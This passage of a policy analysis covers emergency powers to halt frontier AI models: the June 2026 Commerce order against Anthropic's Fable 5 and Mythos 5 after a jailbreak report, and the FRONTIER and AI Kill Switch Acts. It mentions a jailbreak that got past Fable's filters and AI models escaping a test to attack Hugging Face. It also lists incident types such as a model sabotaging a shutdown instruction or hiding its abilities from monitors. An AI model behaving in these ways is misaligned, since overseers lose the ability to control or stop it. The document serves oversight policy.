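An AI version should start from a trigger that a public body sets before anyone tests the model. The rule might apply whenever a model with its safeguards switched on completes a listed dangerous task in at least 15 of 300 attempts. If Osprey succeeded 20 times, the evaluator would report the result and the official's time to respond would start running. In Washington, the FAA had records of thousands of encounters but apparently no threshold at which someone had to close the route. Refusing access should also be a trigger, or a developer could avoid a bad result by withholding the model.

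One named official with the power to act should have to answer a technical finding. A finding about Osprey's hacking ability could interest the Commerce Department, the NSA, the Treasury and Homeland Security, and if all four received it, each might wait for the others. Requiring California's Office of Emergency Services to answer would achieve little, because that office cannot restrict a model. The FRONTIER Act meets both conditions in its most urgent cases, because an IVO would refer its finding to the commerce secretary.

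Ninety days is too long for AI, since Osprey could be on sale two weeks after outside testers first see it. A workable rule might require a short reply within 72 hours, stating any immediate steps, and full reasons within 14 days. The rule also has to cover officials who don't reply, because the energy secretary let the DNFSB's 30-day deadline pass with no obvious consequence. The mildest remedy is to send the unanswered finding to the legislature automatically and let a court order the official to reply, but not dictate the decision. A stronger one would limit Osprey to vetted customers until the official answered. That would probably get faster replies, but it would let the evaluator temporarily restrict models, which is hard to reconcile with limiting its role to giving evidence.

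Officials should separate disagreement about the evidence from disagreement about what to do in their written reasons. Suppose the evaluator puts the chance of a disaster at 3% and the government has set its threshold for a halt at 2%. An official who refuses to order a halt should have to state whether the 3% is too high or whether something about this case justifies accepting it, not just that the government "takes safety seriously". Other experts can then check a claim about the evidence, and voters can judge a decision to accept the risk.

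The finding and the reply should then go on a public record, with a summary in place of any details that would help an attacker. The record should include any comments an official made on a draft. By statute, the DNFSB must already publish related correspondence from the secretary with each recommendation.

### Pressure on evaluators and too many warnings

A duty to respond gives officials a new reason to interfere with evaluators. If a result above the trigger would force the commerce secretary to restrict a popular model or publicly defend leaving it alone, the secretary would prefer a result below the trigger. The secretary would then be tempted to appoint a friendlier director or ask for another round of tests.

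This objection is serious, but leaving evaluators powerless does not keep politics away. CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing some of its findings in 2026, when officials had no duty to answer them. A fixed trigger also makes it harder to pressure evaluators. An official can ask an evaluator to soften a recommendation without leaving much evidence, but changing 20 successes to 14 would mean falsifying a result that other testers might check by repeating the test. The evaluator would still need protection from dismissal and a right of access not controlled by the official who must answer the finding.

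Evaluators might also warn too often. People will blame an evaluator much more for missing a disaster than for raising a false alarm, so its staff are safest reporting everything. Officials who receive 50 alerts a year would soon start answering them with a standard letter, and they could send the same letter in response to a serious warning.

The DNFSB's record suggests that this is avoidable. In the 2024 fiscal year the board sent the department 20 letters with technical reports on safety problems and asked for a reply to 10 of them, but GAO's September 2025 review found that the board's latest formal recommendation dated from January 2024. The board used the full procedure for a few problems and letters for the rest, though vacant seats may explain some of this restraint. An AI evaluator could do the same, with a formal answer required only for results above the trigger. Outsiders could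 also check the evaluator's judgement over time by asking it to predict fairly common events, such as whether someone will break a model's safeguards within a month of release.

The official might also overreact. A minister who rejects a written warning and turns out to be wrong will probably lose office, while one who halts a harmless model may face only complaints from its developer and customers. The minister should therefore have to give reasons for acting as well as for refusing, and to estimate what a halt will cost and who will bear that cost. Hospitals that relied on Osprey could then use the minister's figures to challenge a halt.

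## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The department did not publish its reasons, its evidence or an estimate of what the halt would cost. No American law gives an official a specific power to stop an AI model. The department instead used export controls, which usually restrict sales of goods such as advanced chips to foreign buyers.

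### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people, so it gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. The public version, Fable 5, had filters that blocked requests related to hacking.

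On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic left them running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

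The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised what the letter meant and phoned Lutnick that night, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

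### How Anthropic got the models back

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 18 June | Four members of the House ask Lutnick for his legal basis and evidence |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows a list of organisations to use Mythos 5; Fable 5 stays blocked |
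| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

The 26 June letter covered the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic said the listed organisations are American and run or defend critical infrastructure.

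The 30 June letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing them and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm Spencer Fane represented Legion, but the passages it quotes support the criticism.

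Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for federal testing, though no American law required the filter or these commitments.

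### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products that have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can add a type of product to a public control list, where every exporter can see that it is controlled, but adding it takes time.

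An "is informed" letter is faster. BIS writes privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, and the requirement applies at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Commerce had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. BIS does not have to consult the public first, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies consult on new rules and lets courts review their actions. A company that ignores a letter risks criminal and civil penalties.

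Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

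The second provision concerns a short list of countries, but the letter restricted nationals of every country, including close allies. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says that using this worry to justify a worldwide restriction has no precedent. On the first provision, the House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies.

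### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Commerce's legal case is strongest for the model's weights, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Sending the weights abroad would export the technology itself. Showing them to a French engineer in San Francisco would be a "deemed export", which the rules treat as a shipment to France. But customers send prompts over the internet and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

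BIS had long treated this kind of remote use as a service, not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the bureau's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not "release" it, and without a release there is no deemed export.

The essay expects Commerce to cite distillation in reply, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Remote use can therefore transfer some of a model's ability abroad, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models this way. But engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreign national in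 the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why laborious copying should count for models but not for other software.

Rozenshtein discusses another theory, based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. This could justify restricting dangerous answers, but to block every answer, including help with a shopping list, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

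In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. That suggests many members thought BIS lacked that power, although legislatures sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. Overall, the published legal arguments favour Anthropic on remote use.

No court decided whether Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion, which has employees in Canada, sued on that ground but dropped the case once the restrictions ended. Anthropic, which had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, never sued. It got its models back by negotiating in less than three weeks, probably much sooner than it would have through a final judgment.

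### Other powers that officials might have used

Five weeks before the order, the White House was considering a mandatory review of new models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked for a law that would allow such a review and did not find a good one.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 seemed the most likely source of legal authority, since President Biden had used it in 2023 to require AI testing. Congress wrote it so that the government could get the goods it needs in a war or emergency. One part lets the president make factories fill defence contracts first. Another offers loan guarantees and other incentives to producers of critical materials. A third lets officials question companies and inspect their records, mainly to find weak points in defence supply chains. Ball and Frazier argue that none of these powers fits an order to hand over a commercial model for testing,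 especially when the model has little to do with a particular defence programme.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Ball and Frazier briefly dismiss relying on it as a stretch that courts would probably reject. The *Harvard Law Review* essay gives it more credit on one point, because American sanctions on Russia under the act already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using the act to control "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. An existing emergency declaration on information technology offers little help because it covers imports from foreign adversaries, and Fable was an American export.

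Ball and Frazier recommended a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks instead. If CAISI found a serious hacking risk, the federal cybersecurity agency could in some circumstances use an emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others strengthen their defences before the launch.

Like these other acts, export law does not authorise compulsory testing. But once Commerce had shown it could shut a model down, Anthropic offered the government much of the early access officials had wanted.

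### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyberweapon work, that Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Commerce acted reluctantly. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

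Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor weaknesses, all already known. The company later tested eight other models, including some from competitors, on the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one weakness. All eight, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce it.

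Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could check the claim. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, said the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government published nothing that would let outsiders check its account.

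Anthropic's evidence shows that the weaknesses in the report were minor, but it does not fully address the government's concern. Officials may have feared what else the same method could unlock. Fable's filters were the main barrier between the public and Mythos-level hacking abilities, and a filter that fails on a harmless request might also fail on a dangerous one. Anthropic replied that it had set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak had bypassed the filters only for requests within that margin.

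*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a policy choice between restricting only models that add to what attackers can already do and restricting any model with a dangerous ability. The threshold formula p × L > c favours the first approach, because halting Fable would prevent little loss if criminals could get the same help elsewhere. However, an administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, which suggests officials were judging the model's full abilities, not just what Amazon had found.

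The order may also have had another motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials were worried about a suspected Chinese group getting into Mythos. Hoefer notes that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. If this was the real reason, a better filter on Fable would not have solved the problem.

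### CAISI's tests and the people who decided

Anthropic said that before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the model could do. CAISI apparently ran tests days before the shutdown, but they seem to have had little influence on the decision. The results are not public, so it is unclear whether they supported the order.

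CAISI had more say over the restoration. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to more fixes. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, its technical view was an argument against the order.

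Lutnick signed the letter, and Axios reports that he acted at President Trump's direction. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had first taken the warning to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, in which Lutnick apparently played a smaller part. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Most of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had an interest in how the events were portrayed.

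Formally, the government had separated measuring the risk from deciding what to do about it, because CAISI tested the model and Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, signed the order. But Lutnick did not have to read CAISI's findings or explain why he disagreed with them. The evidence that did reach senior officials came from Amazon, which had conflicting interests. It stood to lose money as an investor if Fable went offline, but it also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

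### Standard, record, hearing and reasons

No published standard defined when a jailbreak justified a shutdown, so even a careful developer could not have known in advance what would count as too dangerous. Hoefer points out that CAISI could already test models, but that nothing linked its findings to particular restrictions. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of Fable's release and heard no objection.

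Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score would depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. Officials could use these scores to set a threshold for action. But if the companies also chose the threshold, they would again be deciding how much risk the public must accept.

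There is equally little technical evidence on record. Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. A US official later said that the government had run its own tests, but did not make clear whether it had finished them before sending the letter. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked for the evaluations and the names of those who had carried them out.

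Anthropic argued its case by phone for hours, but only to the officials who were demanding that it withdraw the model. No independent party heard both sides, and customers such as Legion had no chance to describe what they would lose.

Lutnick's letter cited the legal provisions it relied on but gave no factual basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic therefore had to infer what it needed to fix. The restrictions applied "until further notice", so officials had no deadline for justifying them again. On 3 August, five senators asked the administration what standards it used and how a company could challenge a restriction, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

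### The case for speed and secrecy

Officials had some good reasons to act quickly. Fable was already public, and if the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, attackers could have exploited it while a formal hearing took place. Hoefer, who wants clearer standards, accepts that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Officials also had reason to keep the jailbreak method secret, since publishing it could have helped criminals.

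The order took Fable offline about a day after Amazon's call. That was faster than the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX, which came three days after the plane's second crash.

The government can justify skipping a hearing as urgent only at the start. The restrictions lasted 18 days, long enough for an independent official to hear both sides in private. Commerce could also have stated how severe it thought the jailbreak was, who had tested it and what Anthropic had to do, without revealing the jailbreak method. The House members offered to discuss the matter in a classified meeting.

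Export control was also a poor match for the danger, because an American criminal could misuse Fable as easily as a foreign one. The order cut off everyone only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. If it could have, the model would have stayed open to American criminals while security teams in allied countries lost access. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A similar order might therefore not take a model offline.

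### GPT-5.6 and the effect on other developers

OpenAI limited the release of its next model without receiving a comparable letter. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said it had limited the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step. On 3 July the wider release was still on hold, and the company was in daily technical discussions with officials. Transformer later reported that the administration had approved the model.

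OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models in an evening. One person told Axios after the order that companies "will not screw with the White House". A request is even harder to check than a letter, because it need not cite a law and may leave nothing to challenge in court.

Limiting customer access also does nothing about the risk inside a company, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

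### Amodei's proposal for a blocking power

Only days before the order against his company's models, Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. His essay on AI policy, which Rozenshtein quotes, also called for protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Sacks has long accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI's dangers to win rules that favour large companies. A blocking power could favour them if only the largest developers could afford the assessments. But Anthropic was asking for a power that officials could use against its own products. Even after the shutdown, in a statement that evening, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts".

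Under Amodei's plan, Amazon's report would not have been enough for a shutdown. Someone outside both companies would have had to assess the jailbreak, and CAISI and AISI could have started quickly because both had worked on Fable's safeguards. Lutnick would have had grounds for an order only if they agreed with Amazon, and Anthropic would then have found it much harder to call the order a misunderstanding. Someone would still have to decide how much danger counts as "unacceptable" risk, which is the essay's main test.

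## How a statutory emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a more definite test than Amodei's "unacceptable" one. Section 8 would require written reasons, a hearing and expiry dates, none of which Anthropic had in June 2026. The bill would be a large improvement, but a secretary could still keep a model offline for up to 45 days on weak evidence without having to defend most of the decision in court.

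### What the secretary has to find

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California's law, as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

The word "imminent" therefore limits the secretary's power less than it seems to, because it describes the risk rather than the disaster. Suppose Osprey can help build a cyberweapon, and Northmoor's filter misses one such request in a thousand. The secretary could argue that a material risk already exists, even though nobody has attacked anything yet and perhaps nobody will for years. AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, so on this reading several leading models might qualify at the same time. The secretary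 could then choose which developer to act against.

The bill does not define "material" or set a minimum probability, nor does Section 8 require the secretary to weigh the cost of a halt. If the threshold formula put the break-even point at a 2% chance of disaster, the secretary could apparently still order a halt at 0.5%, or decline to order one at 10%. An emergency may not leave time to weigh costs, which could justify omitting that step from the first order, but it is harder to justify letting the secretary ignore costs months later.

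An order can cover only certain customers, uses or means of access, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. The secretary could therefore limit Osprey to checked customers instead of shutting it down. An order can also stop training or a company's internal use of a model, which matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. It can apply to any company that has trained a model above the bill's computing threshold, whatever its revenue, so Northmoor could receive one even while it was too small to need an IVO.

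### From a warning to an order

Suppose Northmoor has since grown large enough to need an IVO. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the IVO concludes that Osprey's weak safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk. It must refer the matter to the secretary as soon as practicable, and no later than 9 a.m. on Thursday. Before deciding, the secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security, who licenses the IVOs and receives their reports. The secretary does not need the under secretary's agreement.

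Leaving the decision to one cabinet member makes it clear whom to blame. But the secretary could overrule the under secretary, the main technical official in the process, without telling anyone, because the written reasons for an order need not mention the under secretary's advice.

The secretary also has no deadline for considering the referral and need not answer the IVO, and so must give reasons for halting Osprey but not for ignoring the warning. Congress could fix this by requiring a written answer within 72 hours. The secretary may also act without a referral, for example on a warning from CAISI or a competitor.

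If the secretary decides to act, they first issue a provisional order. Before doing so, they must normally notify Northmoor and give it a chance to fix the problem and argue its case. If the danger is too urgent for that, the secretary can issue the order without notice, but must explain why in writing and give Northmoor a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

A provisional order needs only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, and it takes effect when Northmoor receives it. It must describe what makes Osprey dangerous, the basis for the order, the timetable for complying and the conditions for lifting it. If Northmoor could make a change that would remove the danger, the order must describe that change.

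### The 45-day clock

Northmoor has 10 days from receiving the order to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses 45 days after service or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first, unless a final order replaces it. The table counts from the day Northmoor receives the order and assumes the secretary uses all the time allowed.

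| Step | Hearing requested on day 0 | Hearing requested on day 10 | No hearing requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress has a copy of the order | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Secretary decides the hearing | Day 30 | Day 40 | None |
| Provisional order lapses if no final order replaces it | Day 37 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Final order lapses if the secretary issued it on the last possible day | Day 127 | Day 135 | Day 135 |

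Northmoor could get Osprey back eight days sooner by asking at once, but it would have less time to prepare its case. A request on day 8 or later would not get Osprey back before the 45-day limit.

At the hearing, the secretary must give Northmoor all the information the order is based on and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill makes no exception for classified information, so if the best evidence came from a spy, the secretary would have to reveal it to the company or make the case without it. A hearing officer may run the hearing, but the secretary chooses the officer and makes the final decision.

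The deadline puts pressure on the secretary. If Northmoor asks for a hearing and has no decision by day 45, the provisional order lapses, because the secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing is over. The secretary also cannot serve a second provisional order on the same facts.

A final order requires a full finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with the factual basis and main reasons in writing. It lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. This prevents an order from continuing merely because nobody has reviewed it.

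If Northmoor can fix the problem, it also has the quicker option of asking the secretary to lift the order, which it can do at any time. The secretary must answer within 14 days, and must lift the order if Northmoor has met the order's conditions or there is no longer an imminent risk.

Four congressional committees receive a copy of every order within three days, along with any technical assessment. The secretary must publish final orders, redacted where necessary, but does not have to publish provisional ones. The public might therefore learn of a provisional order only when a model stops working, and even then might not learn the official reasons.

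Defying an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop a very large developer, but the prospect of up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations probably would. The attorney general could also get a court to compel compliance without proving that the violation would cause irreparable harm, which the government usually must do.

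### Where the procedure is weak

The secretary can make a final finding without a technical assessment. The bill requires an assessment only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on the finding, and section 8 does not oblige the secretary to publish any. A secretary who wanted to avoid awkward test results could choose not to publish any methods.

The bill drops the requirement for a provisional order. That is defensible on day 0, since AISI's automated tests take a few days and its most intensive ones take several weeks. But evaluators would usually have had enough time to test Osprey properly by the time of the hearing decision. The bill could let the secretary act first and still require an assessment by then. The European Commission, by contrast, needs an evaluation before it can demand measures against a systemic risk.

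The limits on court review are more serious. No court can review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, except for certain constitutional claims. The bill therefore seems to allow a secretary to keep a model offline for 45 days, let the order lapse without replacing it, and never have to defend the evidence for it in court.

The constitutional exception may not help much. It covers claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. A developer that accused the secretary of punishing it for criticising the president would be challenging one use of the power, so a court might decide that the exception did not apply.

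Keeping judges out at first prevents one who knows little about AI from suspending an order while an attack is under way, and the developer can still object at the hearing. But the official who issued the order presides over that hearing. Letting a court review any provisional order after 14 days would still give the government two weeks to deal with the emergency.

Once the order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a timetable within 10 days, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge decides whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, but does not reassess how dangerous the model is.

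Section 8 would also be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control letter issued mainly for that reason would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it in court immediately, sooner than it could challenge a provisional order.

Officials could try to avoid this rule by giving another reason for acting. Commerce could cite the risk from foreign military intelligence, as it did in June, and deny that it was acting against an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Oddly, officials could use a looser procedure for a danger they described as less serious.

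The rule would also mean that if the secretary missed the deadline for the hearing decision and the order lapsed on day 45, no other federal official could halt Osprey on the same ground, even if the danger were real. A short extension that only a court could grant would prevent a missed deadline from putting a dangerous model back online.

### The June order under the bill's standard

Howard Lutnick could probably have served a provisional order against Fable 5 on 12 June if the bill had been law. Officials feared that a jailbreak would give the public access to Mythos-level hacking abilities, and a cyberattack using such abilities could plausibly cause more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would have required only a preliminary determination of that risk.

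Anthropic's best evidence, its test of eight other models, might have helped it less than expected. The bill excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could have replied that the definition covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and that anyone could get this help from a competitor's model. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions.

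The case against Mythos 5 was weaker, because a way to bypass Fable's filters was a poor reason to cut off the few trusted partners who had access to Mythos.

Lutnick's letter would not have met the bill's requirements. It gave no factual basis, described no fix and set no conditions for lifting the restrictions. The 90-minute warning by phone was hardly a fair chance to fix the problem. The bill would have let him skip that step only if he explained in writing why he had to.

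To keep the models offline after 27 July (day 45), he would have needed a final order and evidence that he was willing to show Anthropic. The public record doesn't contain enough information to tell whether he had such evidence. He withdrew the restrictions after 18 days, so he would not have reached that deadline. At that point Anthropic could still have been waiting for a hearing decision, and no court could yet have reviewed the order's factual basis. Under the bill, Anthropic would have received a clear statement of what it had to fix, but the models would not necessarily have been restored any sooner.

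### The AI Kill Switch Act

A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require companies to build the ability to obey an order by stopping a model from producing answers, suspending particular accounts and shutting the whole system down. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, although an order to halt a model is of little use if the company cannot find and stop every copy it is running.

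| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| What must happen first | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, preliminary at first | A "covered incident" |
| Length of order | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Appeal to the department | Hearing decision within 30 days of a request | Request within 48 hours; decision within five days, with silence counting as refusal |
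| Appeal to a court | After a final order | Immediately, up to 60 days after the order |
| Top fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

A covered incident includes a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also includes unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. The secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, which makes a speculative order less likely but may mean the order comes too late. A jailbreak that nobody had yet exploited, such as the one in Amazon's report, probably would not qualify.

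Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because its definition excludes incidents during structured testing and OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped. The government could argue that a test is no longer controlled once the model has broken out. Coverage is also uncertain because the bill applies to companies that make the technology in question available to others, and one of the two models was unreleased.

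The initial definitions cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from such systems. Northmoor, which makes $300 million a year from Osprey at its original size, would not be covered unless it made at least $200 million more from its other models. CISA would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA could therefore close some of these gaps or create new ones.

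The bill handles proportionality and users' needs better than the FRONTIER Act does. The secretary's action must be proportionate to the incident. Officials writing the rules must consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A company that receives an order must warn its users as far as it can. But an order without an expiry date could last for years unless the secretary or a court ended it.

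It would make sense to combine the two bills, taking the required shutdown equipment from one and the expiry dates from the other, but Congress could not simply pass both as written. The FRONTIER Act would override any other law that allowed a halt for imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly mentioned section 8, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security and the developer could then spend the first days of an emergency arguing over which law applied.

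Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to get the AI Kill Switch Act "across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, and its main authors have since disagreed over state laws. Both bills will expire unless they become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

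### Britain's argument over a kill switch

British ministers have no specific power to halt an AI model. Clause 43 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains a power to issue directions, some of which ministers could redact on national security grounds. In February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could still scrutinise redacted directions, and a minister replied "Yes" (Hansard, 2026).

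Some MPs wanted an emergency power written specifically for AI. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, published the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs backed the plan, which included shutdown equipment, regular drills and a right to challenge an order in the High Court. The Commons debated the bill's remaining stages on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but did not add the power.

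The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tried again in the House of Lords in September, calling his version of the kill switch a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Ministers were then exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). But on 11 September the government rejected the kill switch, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

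A British order could not stop a model running in California, but if Osprey were damaging a water company's control system from a British data centre, an order to disconnect it there would still help. A stronger objection is that closing the whole data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks that used it for other things. An order against one AI system would usually do less damage.

The government's October amendment covers inspection, testing and penalties. It drew complaints about haste, and Smith pointed out that ministers had added it at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine Britain's first broad power over AI developers. The Commons business committee later proposed going further, with a regulator that could suspend services. Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee wants safeguards to apply during development as well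 as after release.

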